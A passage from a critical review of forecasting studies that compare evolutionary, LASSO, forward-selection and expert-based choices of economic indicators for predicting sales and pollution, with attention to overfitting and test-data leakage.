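The group's other line of work uses different objectives. In *Embedded Feature Selection in LSTM Networks with Multi-Objective Evolutionary Ensemble Learning*, Espinosa, Jiménez and Palma (2023) divide the training data into five consecutive blocks and treat the error on each block as a separate objective. Their algorithm evolves the network's weights and choice of inputs together. Another model then combines the forecasts of all the networks on the Pareto front. Espinosa et al. report better results than an ordinary LSTM and two other selection methods on air quality data from Italy and Spain.

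The blocks are meant to prevent overfitting, but they aren't enough on their own. A subset that predicts one block better than any other subset does is on the front however badly it predicts the other four, so a subset can survive by luck. The protection has to come from combining many subsets instead of relying on one. More objectives also make dominance rarer. If the objectives are independent, one of two random subsets dominates the other half the time with two objectives, but only 6% of the time with five, so the search has less information about which subsets to keep.

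*Multi-objective evolutionary feature selection for ensemble learning with random forests* (Espinosa, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to random forests with three blocks. The study used 1,000 observations from each of three real records: daily nitrogen dioxide in Lorca, Spain, hourly nitrogen oxides in an Italian city, and hourly oil temperature in an electricity transformer. The models took three lags of each series as inputs and forecast up to three steps ahead, with the last 200 observations used for testing. The study also generated five artificial datasets of 500 observations, with increasing noise, trend and seasonality.

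The table shows the average root mean squared error on the real test data over ten runs, in standard deviations of the training data.

| Method | Lorca | Italian city | Oil temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble from three-block search | 0.234 | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| EAR-FS, neural ranking of inputs with LSTM | 0.296 | 0.181 | 0.233 |
| LSTM, all inputs | 0.656 | 0.375 | 0.366 |
| CancelOut with LSTM | 0.646 | 0.405 | 0.347 |
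| Random forest, all inputs | 0.748 | 0.682 | 0.563 |
| Two-objective wrapper with random forest | 0.853 | 0.574 | 0.568 |

The last two rows matter most for the standard method because they use the same kind of model and differ in whether a two-objective search chose the inputs first. Selection lowered the error by 16% in the Italian city, left it almost unchanged for oil temperature, and raised it by 14% in Lorca, where it kept just one of 30 inputs. On the artificial data, the change ranged from a 14% reduction to a 4% increase. The error fell in five of the eight datasets and rose in three. This comparison uses data held out from the search, which the sales study did not, and the benefit is much less consistent than in that study.

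The ensemble, by contrast, was significantly better on the Diebold–Mariano test in all 63 comparisons on the real data and all 105 on the artificial data. The two-objective wrapper came last on the real data, with six wins and 45 losses.

The size of the ensemble's advantage is hard to believe. If nitrogen dioxide in Lorca varied as much in the test period as in training, the ensemble's error of 0.234 means it explained about 95% of the variance up to three days ahead, compared with 44% for the ordinary random forest. In Lorca and the Italian city, the ensemble's test error was also slightly lower than its training error, which is unusual for such a flexible model.

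A leak of test data could produce this pattern. To prepare data for the combining model, the method fits a forest to each block and records its predictions for that same block. In the published algorithm, the equivalent step for the test period takes the test data and the chosen subsets as inputs, but not the forests already fitted. If the program fits new forests to the test data instead, the combined forecast is based on the values it is meant to predict. The listing is too brief to show whether this happened, so the result needs checking against the code before anyone relies on it. Some printed figures are also wrong, since the tables give the same number for the maximum and minimum error over ten runs, and that number is below the average.

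### Evidence on market indicators

Fernando Jiménez co-wrote the sales study and all of the Murcia group's studies of surrogates and time blocks, so none of them is an independent replication of another. Espinosa and colleagues mention a study from outside the group, by Niu and others, that combines ReliefF with a multi-objective wrapper for financial prediction. The Murcia studies use product attributes, pollutants, weather and electrical loads. They compare the method with other algorithms and with using every input, but not with a selection made by experts.

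The results apply only partly to monthly sales. Pollution and temperature records have hundreds or thousands of observations and a few dozen inputs, and most of those inputs are physically connected to the target. With 60 months of sales, a split of 60%, 20% and 20% leaves 36 months for training and 12 for validation. In the three-block version, each block would have 16 months, and five-fold cross-validation within a block would test each model on about three months at a time.

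A very large pool is also a problem for the search itself. Espinosa and colleagues' 2025 experiments used up to 1,503 inputs, and run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The pool in Sagaert and colleagues' tyre study was more than 500 times larger. Jiménez and colleagues start each subset at a random size between one input and the whole pool. With their population of 1,000, the smallest starting subset from the tyre pool would typically contain about 800 inputs, while the sales history covers only 60 months. This method therefore needs pre-screening too.

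## Expert pre-selection at a supplier to the tyre industry

Partial mutual information, genetic programming and evolutionary wrappers are hard to apply to a pool of 814,212 candidate inputs, so a forecaster who wants to use them has to shrink the pool first. Someone who knows the market can do that, and Sagaert and colleagues measured how much it helped in their tyre study. They ran LASSO, an embedded method, on the full pool and on the 1.6% of it that matched a manager's keywords, then compared both with forecasts that used no indicators.

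The firm sells raw material to tyre makers. The four target series are its monthly sales for passenger tyres and for truck tyres in the United States and the European Union. The first training period runs from January 2007 to June 2012, or 66 months, and the forecast origin then moves forward one month at a time. Sagaert, Aghezzaf and colleagues report seven origins in a second account of the experiment, *Temporal Big Data for Tire Industry Tactical Sales Forecasting*. With forecasts up to 12 months ahead, the test months therefore run from July 2012 to December 2013.

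### From an interview to 1,082 indicators

The candidate indicators came from FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Sagaert and colleagues took all 67,851 monthly series that had a complete and current record.

The researchers then interviewed the firm's supply chain manager, using the latest quarterly industry reports to guide the discussion. The manager had to explain why each factor that might affect sales over the coming year should matter. This produced a list of keywords that the manager found reasonable, and the researchers collected every series in the database related to any of them. That left 1,082 indicators, or 12,984 inputs at twelve lags each.

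Suppose the manager reasoned that more road freight wears out more truck tyres. A search for "freight" would find the Freight Transportation Services Index but miss the series on vehicle miles travelled, unless another keyword matched it. The manager did not have to judge individual series or guess lags, so the pre-selection took one interview.

Sagaert and colleagues don't publish the keywords, so nobody can repeat the pre-selection exactly. They also don't say when the interview took place. If it was after 2013, the manager already knew how sales had developed in the test months, and that could have influenced the keywords.

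### How LASSO makes the final choice

LASSO minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its input, so the forecaster first rescales each input to mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise, converting a series from dollars to millions of dollars would change its penalty.

With a single input, LASSO moves the ordinary regression coefficient $b$ towards zero by $\tau = \lambda/(2n)$, or sets it to zero if $|b| < \tau$. With $\tau = 0.2$, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.15 becomes 0. LASSO therefore understates the effect of the indicators it keeps, but this bias is usually worth accepting when the record is short.

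In the earlier tyre example, the model keeps only one of the two correlated rubber price indices. With sales also scaled to variance 1, the first index has a correlation of 0.6 with sales, so its coefficient is 0.4. The second index has correlations of 0.57 with sales and 0.95 with the first index, so its covariance with the part of sales that the model leaves unexplained is $0.57 - 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.19$. This is below 0.2, so the second index stays out. Car registrations, with a correlation of 0.3 with sales and none with rubber prices, get a coefficient of 0.1.

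In a real sample, which of two nearly identical indicators LASSO keeps often depends on chance. If the second index had happened to follow sales more closely over those 66 months, it would probably have replaced the first, and the forecasts would hardly have changed.

Sagaert and colleagues set $\lambda$ by ten-fold cross-validation on the training data, with six or seven months in each fold. To guard against overfitting, they moved one standard deviation of the cross-validation errors away from the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error, towards a stronger penalty and fewer indicators.

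This procedure has a weakness with monthly data because glmnet, the R package they used, assigns months to folds at random by default. The months on either side of a held-back month therefore usually remain in the training data, and a slow-moving series at about the right level can predict the missing month even if it does not lead sales.

Because each horizon allows different lags, they fitted a separate model for every series, origin and horizon. That makes 336 models for each version of LASSO, each producing one forecast.

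### Overall accuracy

The table gives the MAPE averaged over all twelve horizons.

| Method | Indicators available | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO, expert pool | 1,082 | 15.1 |
| Exponential smoothing | None | 15.3 |
| LASSO, full pool | 67,851 | 15.6 |
| LASSO, expert pool plus past sales | 1,082 | 15.7 |
| Naive forecast (repeat the last month) | None | 17.2 |
| Holt-Winters, the company's method | None | 18.6 |
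| Regression on the most correlated indicator | 1,082 | 20.3 |
| Stepwise regression | 20 most correlated of the 1,082 | 21.1 |

Sagaert and colleagues report that the error fell by 18.8%, from the company's 18.6 to 15.1. Nearly all of this gain is possible without indicators. The company's method, Holt-Winters, is a form of exponential smoothing that always includes a trend and a seasonal pattern. The method in the second row tries many forms of exponential smoothing and uses a version of the Akaike criterion to pick one. This change alone cuts the error by 17.7%. The best LASSO model lowers the error by a further 0.2 points, or a little over 1%.

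The company's method probably did badly because it projects a trend, and Sagaert and colleagues found no significant trend in the four series. Forecasts that project one anyway will be less accurate with each month ahead. Holt-Winters had the lowest error of any method at one month ahead (11.0), but its error more than doubled to 25.2 at ten months.

In *Temporal Big Data*, Sagaert and colleagues report a 16.1% gain for LASSO on the full pool, comparing it only with the company's method and the one-indicator regression. They leave out exponential smoothing, which would have given the firm a slightly larger gain without external data.

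The two conventional regressions did worse than repeating last month's sales, although they drew on the same pool of expert-chosen indicators as the best LASSO model. Sagaert and colleagues blame the stepwise method's narrow search and overlap among the indicators. Apparently, having experts choose a good pool doesn't make up for a poor final selection from it.

Sagaert and colleagues report no significance test for any of these differences. The 336 errors for each method come from only 72 sales figures, 18 months for each of four series. Even if those 72 figures were independent and the difference between two methods' percentage errors had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.6 points, three times the margin between LASSO and exponential smoothing. The half-point difference between the expert pool and the full pool is also too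 small to rely on.

### Short and long horizons

The averages hide a clear pattern by horizon. The last column is an ex post version of LASSO on the expert pool.

| Months ahead | Exponential smoothing | LASSO, expert pool | LASSO, full pool | LASSO, expert pool, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
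| 5 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| 7 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 16.5 | 12.7 |
| 9 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 17.5 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| 11 | 18.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| 12 | 16.0 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| All | 15.3 | 15.1 | 15.6 | 13.8 |

Over the first six months, LASSO on the expert pool has an average error of 13.3, which is 13% lower than the 15.2 for exponential smoothing. Over the last six months, its average error is 17.0, compared with 15.5 for exponential smoothing. At twelve months, where only indicators at lag 12 are available, it does much worse than repeating the latest sales figure, which has an error of 16.2.

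The firm uses different forecast horizons for different decisions. It has to order raw materials four to six months ahead, where LASSO has an average error of 13.4, compared with 15.3 for exponential smoothing. To make good use of its plants, it needs to know demand nine to twelve months ahead, where exponential smoothing has the lower error, 17.3 compared with 19.4. Using LASSO for the first six months and exponential smoothing after that would have given an overall error of 14.4. But that figure depends on choosing the switching point after seeing the results, so it would need checking on later data.

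The horizons also cover different months. With seven origins, the one-month forecasts are for July 2012 to January 2013, while the twelve-month forecasts are for June to December 2013. Comparing two methods at the same horizon is still fair, but LASSO's poor result at twelve months may be partly due to those particular months rather than the length of the horizon.

### What the keywords contributed

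The expert pool gave a lower error than the full pool at nine of the twelve horizons. Most of its advantage comes from the forecasts seven and eight months ahead, where its error was 2.7 and 3.7 points lower. Over the other ten horizons, the average error is 15.7 for the expert pool and 15.6 for the full pool. Sagaert and colleagues found exponential smoothing and LASSO on the expert pool unexpectedly accurate at seven and eight months, and traced this to a single series. The evidence that the manager's keywords improved accuracy therefore comes largely from one product line in one market.

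A small effect from pre-selection is not very surprising, because the highest correlation that arises by chance grows very slowly with the number of candidates. If all the inputs were independent noise, the best of 814,212 would typically have a correlation of about 0.55 with a 66-month target. After removing 98% of them, the best of the remaining 12,984 would still have a correlation of about 0.47. Keywords can also remove good indicators. At twelve months ahead, the full pool did better by 4.3 points, perhaps because some useful slow-moving series matched none of the manager's keywords.

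The comparison does not control for the size of the pool. Running LASSO on random sets of 1,082 series would have shown whether the manager's knowledge helped or whether any set of that size would have done as well.

The study also doesn't show how well experts do on their own. Sagaert and colleagues wanted to include a regression specified entirely by the firm's experts, but the experts couldn't name a small set of indicators. The Lancaster Centre for Forecasting's *Improved tactical sales forecasting for global supply chains* similarly describes choosing from so many series by judgement alone as almost impossible. A different manager might have given different keywords, and one interview can't show how much that would matter. The firm may also not be typical, since LASSO did poorly at a maker of cleaning products.

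### The cost of not knowing the future

Knowing the indicators' future values lowers the error of LASSO on the expert pool from 15.1 to 13.8, or by 8.6%. About three-quarters of this improvement comes from the horizons of ten to twelve months. Up to eight months ahead, the difference is never more than 0.6 points, so the firm loses little there by using only figures it already has. (Sagaert and colleagues write that the ex post error is lower at every horizon, but at seven months it is 11.8 against 11.5.)

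Even with the indicators' future values known, LASSO's error at twelve months is 18.3, compared with 16.0 for exponential smoothing. Missing recent values therefore explain only about two-thirds of LASSO's original gap to exponential smoothing at that horizon. The rest must have other causes, such as coefficients that were out of date a year later.

The results at one month ahead raise a doubt about the 8.6%. The ex ante model can already use all twelve lags at that horizon, so the ex post model should give the same error if it uses the same lags. But LASSO's error falls from 13.5 ex ante to 13.1 ex post, and stepwise regression's falls from 17.9 to 12.5. The ex post models may also have used indicator values from the month being forecast, which would make future data look more valuable than the missing lags alone would. Sagaert and colleagues don't explain the difference.

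The ex ante forecasts are also probably somewhat more accurate than a firm could achieve in practice. They use every indicator's figure for a month as soon as that month ends, but statistical offices often publish weeks later and revise their figures afterwards, so a firm would have to use older and rougher data.

*Demand Planning Excellence* (2025), a research-outreach article from Scientia, states that forecasts with macroeconomic indicators were 8.6% more accurate than traditional ones in car manufacturing. It gives no source for the figure, which looks like a misreading of the 2017 result. The 8.6% in that result compares two versions of LASSO, one of which no firm could use.

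### Indicators that LASSO kept choosing

From the expert pool, LASSO selected an average of 15 inputs for forecasts one month ahead and 10 for forecasts twelve months ahead. Across all origins and horizons, it used 88 different inputs per series, from about 61 indicators. Between one and seven inputs per series were permanent choices. Employment at car dealers, national passenger car registrations and consumer prices for solid fuels were among the most persistent indicators. Registrations usually led sales by one to four months. As the horizon lengthened, LASSO often kept the same indicator but used a longer lag.

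The choices from the full pool are harder to connect with tyres. Labour statistics made up 18.5% of them, consumer prices 12.4%, government services 9.6% and food manufacturing 5.0%, compared with 6.4% for transport and the car industry. These shares would mean more if we knew how many series of each type the pool contained. A count of local government jobs might follow the business cycle closely enough to be useful, or it might have matched 66 months of sales by chance.

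After an adjustment for how often each lag was available, lag 12 made up 18% of the choices from the full pool, about twice the share it would have if all lags were chosen equally often. Seasonality may partly explain this. Many FRED series have their own seasonal pattern, and a single coefficient on one that peaks in the same months as tyre sales can replace several seasonal dummies. LASSO's penalty favours such a series even if it contains no information about next year's economy.

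A larger concern is that one event dominates the training data. The firm's sales collapsed at the end of 2008, when many other economic series were also falling. An indicator could enter the model largely because it fell a few months before tyre sales did in that episode. The test months include no downturn of that size, so they can't show whether the chosen indicators would predict the next one, which is the main reason a firm would want them.

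### Later studies of stock and production

In *Incorporating macroeconomic leading indicators in tactical capacity planning* (2018), Sagaert, Kourentzes and colleagues repeated their exercise at five plants of a tyre manufacturer. They asked a plant manager to cut the FRED series to 1,011. They trained on data up to 2012 and tested forecasts up to six months ahead on data from 2013 and 2014. LASSO's root mean squared error was on average 15% higher than that of exponential smoothing, and it was higher at every horizon, although LASSO had done best at these horizons in the first study.

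Sagaert and colleagues then simulated production and stock with each forecast. For any given fill rate (the share of demand the firm can meet from stock), LASSO required the least stock. It also gave the steadiest production plan. They conclude that forecast accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of a planning decision.

They attribute the result to LASSO's lower forecast uncertainty, but they estimated that uncertainty from errors on the training data. A method that has searched 12,132 inputs will fit its training data closely whether or not it forecasts well, and LASSO's test errors were larger than those of exponential smoothing. Another explanation seems more likely to me. Stock depends on total demand over six months, not on each month separately. Over that period, a method that misses by 10 units every month in the same direction is off by 60 in total, while one that misses by 11.5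 units a month in random directions is typically off by only 28. Exponential smoothing tends to miss in the same direction each month, because a wrong level carries through to every later month.

A simulation can also vary the safety margin until each method reaches the target fill rate. A firm has to set the margin beforehand, and if it underestimates the uncertainty, it will run short more often than planned.

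To forecast sales of individual products, Sagaert, De Vuyst and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of macroeconomic leading indicators for tactical sales forecasting*, chose indicators for the total sales of a business unit. They made separate forecasts for the unit, its five plants and 14 combinations of customer and product, then adjusted them all to add up, which passed information from the indicators down to the product forecasts. Six months ahead, the product-level MAPE was 35.3, against 37.4 for exponential smoothing. The indicators may have contributed little to this improvement, because this kind of adjustment often improves forecasts by itself and the study did not test it without indicators. The researchers had expected the estimated uncertainty to fall, but it rose by 30% to 90%.

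*Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (Kourentzes, 2022) summarises a later study of the same idea at a global manufacturer. This study includes the missing comparison, testing indicators alone, adjusted forecasts alone, and the two together. Most of the benefit for stock came from the combination. The summary contains no error figures. The study's design matches that of *Inventory management with leading indicator augmented hierarchical forecasts* (Sagaert and Kourentzes, 2025).

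The most favourable accuracy result comes from Verstraete, Aghezzaf and Desmet (2020), in *A leading macroeconomic indicators' based framework to automatically generate tactical sales forecasts*. They used LASSO and indicators only for the long-term trend, and forecast the seasonal part by repeating last year's pattern. Across three case studies, the MAPE was 25.6% lower than with the best conventional methods. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2017 study, where the improvement was only about 1%. Separating the trend may help by keeping seasonal patterns from affecting which indicators LASSO picks. Three cases are few, however, and because the selection was fully automatic, the result doesn't show whether a manager's keywords are useful.

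All these models are linear in the indicators, and the 2017 study left nonlinear effects as an open question. Sagaert has since tried gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. According to Scientia, indicators improved stock decisions in case companies, both with LASSO and with gradient boosting. The article has no figures for either method, so it doesn't show whether gradient boosting captured nonlinear effects that a linear model missed. Letting a firm choose its own indicators also invites confirmation bias, according to the article. Keywords from a single manager carry that risk, although LASSO can discard an indicator the manager favours if it doesn't fit the sales record.

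## Manual choice against automatic search at a maker of cleaning products

The experts in the tyre study supplied keywords but couldn't name a short list of indicators, so that study has no forecast based on human choice alone. Döring, Grumbach and Reusch (2024) tested such a forecast in *Optimizing Sales Forecasts through Automated Integration of Market Indicators*. They picked 18 indicators by hand and compared them with three automatic selections, using sales data from a medium-sized German company that makes cleaning supplies and machines for businesses. The hand-picked indicators gave the least accurate forecasts on average, and an automatic search called forward selection gave by far the most accurate. But the researchers used the same 12 months to choose indicators by forward selection and to measure its error.

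The forecasts covered monthly sales of three products, labelled BC1, BC2 and BC3. Each product had two training periods, January 2016 to April 2021 (64 months) and January 2019 to April 2021 (28 months), which makes six datasets. All six have the same test period, May 2021 to April 2022, which includes the start of the war in Ukraine.

Döring and colleagues fed each selection into two forecasting models, SARIMAX and NeuralProphet. SARIMAX adds seasonal terms to the ARIMAX model. NeuralProphet, which its developers designed for users with little training in forecasting, sums separate components for trend, seasonality, special events, past sales and past values of the indicators. The team used NeuralProphet's default settings.

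### From 7,550 datasets to 48

The indicators came from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. Of its 7,550 datasets, 273 were monthly. The researchers read these datasets' descriptive labels and picked by hand those that could matter for sales of cleaning products, which left 133 datasets. Only 48 of those went back to 2016.

The 48 datasets still contained 11,944 series. Döring and colleagues kept one series from each because the series within a dataset often had similar shapes, but they don't explain how they picked it. This step removed 99.6% of the series, and picking different ones, such as those for another country or branch of industry, might have changed every later result.

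People used their judgement to discard half of the monthly datasets before any algorithm ran, although the paper's abstract presents working without expert knowledge as an advantage of automatic selection.

### Four selections

The correlation method is meant to find indicators that move with sales but not with each other. The researchers required a correlation with sales of at least 0.75, then kept only those indicators whose correlation with one another was below 0.30. They report selecting three indicators for each 64-month dataset and four for each 28-month dataset.

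Those counts are impossible if both thresholds apply to absolute correlations. With every series scaled to variance 1, and signs flipped where needed, the sum of three such indicators would have a covariance with sales of at least $3 \times 0.75 = 2.25$. Its variance would be at most $3 + 6 \times 0.30 = 4.8$. Its correlation with sales would then be at least $2.25/\sqrt{4.8} = 1.03$, and no correlation can exceed 1. Perhaps the second threshold was applied to the signed correlation, so that two indicators with a correlation of −0.9 passed as unrelated. Two of the three indicators chosen for BC1 with 64 months concerned crude oil, which also suggests that some of the chosen indicators overlapped.

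LASSO selected 0 to 16 indicators, depending on the dataset. Here it was used only for selection, and SARIMAX and NeuralProphet then estimated new weights without LASSO's shrinkage. The tyre study used the shrunken weights to make its forecasts, so a poor result here is weak evidence of how well LASSO works as a forecasting model.

Forward selection is a wrapper that builds up its set one indicator at a time:

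1. Fit the forecasting model 48 times, each time with a different single indicator, and forecast the test year.
2. Keep the indicator with the lowest MAE.
3. Fit the model 47 times, adding each remaining indicator in turn, and keep the best pair.
4. Continue until all 48 are in, then go back to the set with the lowest MAE.

That takes $48 + 47 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}176$ fits for each dataset and model. For BC1 with 64 months, the two models together needed 12 to 15 hours on an ordinary computer.

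In the usual version of this search, each step adds the input that most improves the fit to the training data, and the test data are not used. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) define the step this way in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*.

For the manual selection, the researchers read the titles and descriptions of the 48 datasets and removed those that seemed irrelevant, to imitate what a practitioner might do. They used the remaining 18 in every model for every product.

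### The reported errors

The table shows the test-year MAE averaged over the six datasets. The researchers say they rescaled the series to a common range, so averaging across products is reasonable, although their tables have no units. The last column shows the number of comparisons in which the model had a lower error with the selected indicators than without any.

| Selection | Indicators | SARIMAX | NeuralProphet | Better than no indicators |
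|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | |
| Correlation | 3 or 4 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 5 of 12 |
| LASSO | 0 to 16 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 4 of 10 |
| Forward selection | 1 to 28 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 12 of 12 |
| Manual | 18 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 4 of 12 |

(LASSO has only ten comparisons because it chose nothing for BC3 with 64 months. NeuralProphet's error there was 17.31, against 17.53 in the run without indicators, so two runs of what should be the same model can differ by about 0.2. For one of the SARIMAX errors under correlation, the paper's text has 23.69 where its table has 26.47. The lower figure would bring that average down to 10.9.)

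Forward selection cut the average error by 63% with SARIMAX and by 36% with NeuralProphet. None of the other methods helped reliably. When correlation, LASSO or the researchers selected at least one indicator, error fell in 13 comparisons and rose in 21.

Döring and colleagues also say they have proven that correlation-based selection improves forecasts when the training data are short. It did so in four of six cases. Six coin tosses give at least four heads 34% of the time, and the six cases are not independent, because they share a test year and cover only three products.

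### Choosing on the test year

Suppose all 48 indicators are useless. Adding any one of them still changes the forecast, and therefore moves the test error up or down by chance. For $N$ independent tries with a bell-curve spread, the best one should beat the average by roughly

$$(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

standard deviations, where $\gamma$ is 0.577 and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. TimelyPortfolio, in *Backtest Overfitting*, takes this approximation from Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, a paper on investment strategies that look good only on the data used to find them. With $N = 48$ it gives 2.26, and the exact value is about 2.2.

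Suppose the error without indicators is 12 and a useless indicator typically shifts it by 1 point either way. The best of the 48 indicators then lowers the reported error to 9.8. The search next tries the other 47, and if their shifts are as large and as random as before, the best of them lowers it to 7.6. A third step lowers it to 5.4. The reported error has fallen by more than half, but in any other year the forecast would be no better than it was without indicators, and probably worse because there are extra weights to estimate.

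Real indicators overlap, so there are fewer independent tries, and gains shrink as the error approaches zero. But a shift of 1 point looks modest for these data. The sets chosen by correlation, by LASSO and by hand changed SARIMAX's error by nearly 6 points on average, up or down. Most of those sets had several indicators, so a single indicator would presumably change the error less.

The results by length of training data point the same way.

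| Average MAE | 64 months | 28 months |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX, no indicators | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| SARIMAX, forward selection | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| SARIMAX, manual | 10.7 | 17.9 |
| NeuralProphet, no indicators | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| NeuralProphet, forward selection | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| NeuralProphet, manual | 13.8 | 16.8 |

Without indicators, SARIMAX does much worse when trained on 28 months of data than on 64. With forward selection, it does slightly better on 28 months, even though it uses 14 to 16 indicators each time. The lowest error in the study, 2.63, comes from 16 indicators fitted to 28 months of BC2. Real relationships should be harder to estimate from less data, but low errors are easier to get by chance. A short record gives erratic weights, which move the forecasts more and so give the search a wider range of errors to pick from.

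The chosen sets are also unstable. For BC1, with the same test year throughout, forward selection kept 1, 15, 28 or 14 indicators depending on the model and the length of the training data. One set included arrivals at tourist accommodation. Döring and colleagues see no link between tourism and industrial cleaning supplies and take the indicator's selection as a reason to try unconventional indicators. The link could be real, since hotels need cleaning, but a search on the test year would have turned up an indicator like this even if it weren't.

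### Does an out-of-sample measure prevent overfitting?

The researchers recognised the risk but argued that they had optimised an out-of-sample error, since the model had no access to the test months when it made its forecasts. This holds for the weights, which come from the training data alone, but not for the list of indicators, because the search compared 1,176 lists on the test months and kept the best one.

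Reunanen (2004), in *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*, tested almost exactly this defence, but for classification instead of forecasting. He ran forward selection on a standard dataset with 40 candidate features. Each set's score was out of sample in the same sense, because the classifier predicted every case after training on the others. The best-scoring set had 12 features and appeared to raise accuracy from about 74% to over 79%. On fresh data, it was 2.4 points less accurate than the full set of 40.

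That search had 1,000 cases. When Reunanen cut them to about 60, close to the cleaning company's 64 months, the apparent gain averaged 22 points, but accuracy on fresh data changed by only about 3. Selection did help his neural networks, where about half of an apparent 34-point gain was real. So forward selection may well have helped the cleaning company, but the reported error can't show by how much.

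The general result predates the cleaning study. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) extends it to any selection criterion computed from a finite sample. Reunanen had already warned in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods* (2003) that the scores guiding a search can't be used to compare two selection methods. The comparison with the manual set uses the scores in this way.

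In *4Cast Lab*, a paper on forecasting software, Gogas (2026) ran just ten models on each of 59 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. At 12 months ahead, the best of the ten on the test data beat a naive benchmark for 68% of the series, but the model chosen on the training data did so for only 36%.

Another finding by Döring and colleagues has the same weakness. The average error across all their forward searches fell until about 13 indicators and then rose, so they suggest capping future searches there, or at 20 to be safe. But a search on the test year would produce this curve even from useless indicators. The first step chooses among 48 indicators and the last has only one left, so the search first adds those that happen to lower the test-year error and then has to add those that raise it. Reunanen's curve also peaked early, at 12 of 40 features, and the peak disappeared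 on fresh data.

Simulations by Hastie and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a properly tested forward selection would still beat LASSO. In one with 70 observations, 30 candidate inputs and a fairly weak signal, LASSO predicted more accurately. Forward selection fits noise more readily than its number of inputs suggests, because searching through 30 candidates for an input gives it more chances to fit noise than using one fixed in advance. Forward selection was more accurate when the signal was stronger and the inputs were uncorrelated, but Hastie and colleagues consider weak signals more typical of noisy real-world data.

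With forward selection, NeuralProphet's median monthly error was higher than without indicators, although the mean was lower. Döring and colleagues attribute this to a few very small errors pulling the mean down. Large errors in the forecasts without indicators seem a likelier cause, since an absolute error can't go below zero but has no upper limit. For BC1 with 28 months, for instance, NeuralProphet without indicators predicted a deep dip in November 2021 that did not occur. The indicators may have prevented a few errors like that while making the forecast for a typical month slightly worse.

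### The handicaps of the manual set

The manual set had no such advantage, and it had some problems of its own. All 18 indicators entered every model, and nobody removed the ones that didn't help. By the earlier formula for estimation error, 18 inputs fitted to 28 months add

$$\frac{18}{28-18-1} = 2$$

times the noise variance to the expected squared error. With 64 months the figure is $18/45 = 0.4$. In root squared error, that is an increase of 73% or 18%, which the indicators would have to make up before they improved anything.

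The results roughly fit this. The manual set beat forecasting without indicators in three of six comparisons with 64 months of data, and in one of six with 28 months.

Overlap between the inputs makes the problem worse. The 18 inputs included producer price indices for industry in total, for the domestic market and for foreign markets, and the total is largely a combination of the other two. Once a model includes two of these indices, the third adds almost no new information, but the formula applies the same penalty for it as for any other input.

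The correlation method used three or four indicators. Fitting four inputs on 28 months of data adds 0.17 times the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error, about a twelfth of what 18 inputs add. Comparing the manual set with the correlation set therefore mixes the effect of how the indicators were chosen with the effect of how many there were.

The researchers chose the indicators themselves, from titles and descriptions, and describe the selection as subjective, so the study did not really test the judgement of people who know the market. The company's sales staff might have known which customers buy which product, and might have given BC1 a different list from BC3. The researchers' 18 picks are weak evidence even for their cautious conclusion that human expertise "does not necessarily lead to optimized forecasting results".

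### Sixty-two lags and straight lines

The SARIMAX set-up makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. Döring and colleagues give its order as (62, 1, 4), meaning 62 past values, one round of differencing and four past errors. They repeat the 62 in the text, so it doesn't look like a misprint. After differencing, 64 months of data leave 63 monthly changes and 28 months leave 27. Both are too few to determine the 66 coefficients the model has even without an indicator. In the one example they plot, adding an indicator didn't change the fit to the training data, as one would expect if the model could already reproduce those data almost exactly.

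The cost formula doesn't apply to a model with more coefficients than months, so the figures of 2 and 0.4 cover only the indicators, not the 66 other coefficients.

They chose this order, too, mainly by its out-of-sample MAE. If "out-of-sample" refers to the test year, the forecasts without indicators also gained some advantage from the test data, though far less than forward selection did.

SARIMAX uses each indicator's value from the month it is forecasting, and for the test year those values were unknown. The researchers filled them in with a simple linear regression for each indicator, which presumably extends it along a straight line. If indicator $p$ follows $a_p + b_p k$ in test month $k$, all the indicators together add

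$$\sum_p \beta_p\,(a_p + b_p k) = A + Bk$$

to the forecast. One indicator or 26, their direct contribution is a single straight line. (They also affect the forecast indirectly, by changing the other coefficients.) Forward selection was thus mostly looking for a combination that tilted the forecast to suit one particular year. It can't have picked up turning points during that year, which are a large part of what a firm wants from an indicator.

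This would explain the single indicator it kept for BC1 with 64 months of data, a business survey of the service sector. The researchers suspect the survey helped by chance, because its trend resembled the trend in the product's sales.

Test data may also have entered the training data. The researchers merged sales and indicators, then smoothed, rescaled and detrended them, and they list the split into training and test data as a later step. If they worked in that order, the smoothed figure for April 2021 could include part of May's sales.

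### A fair rerun

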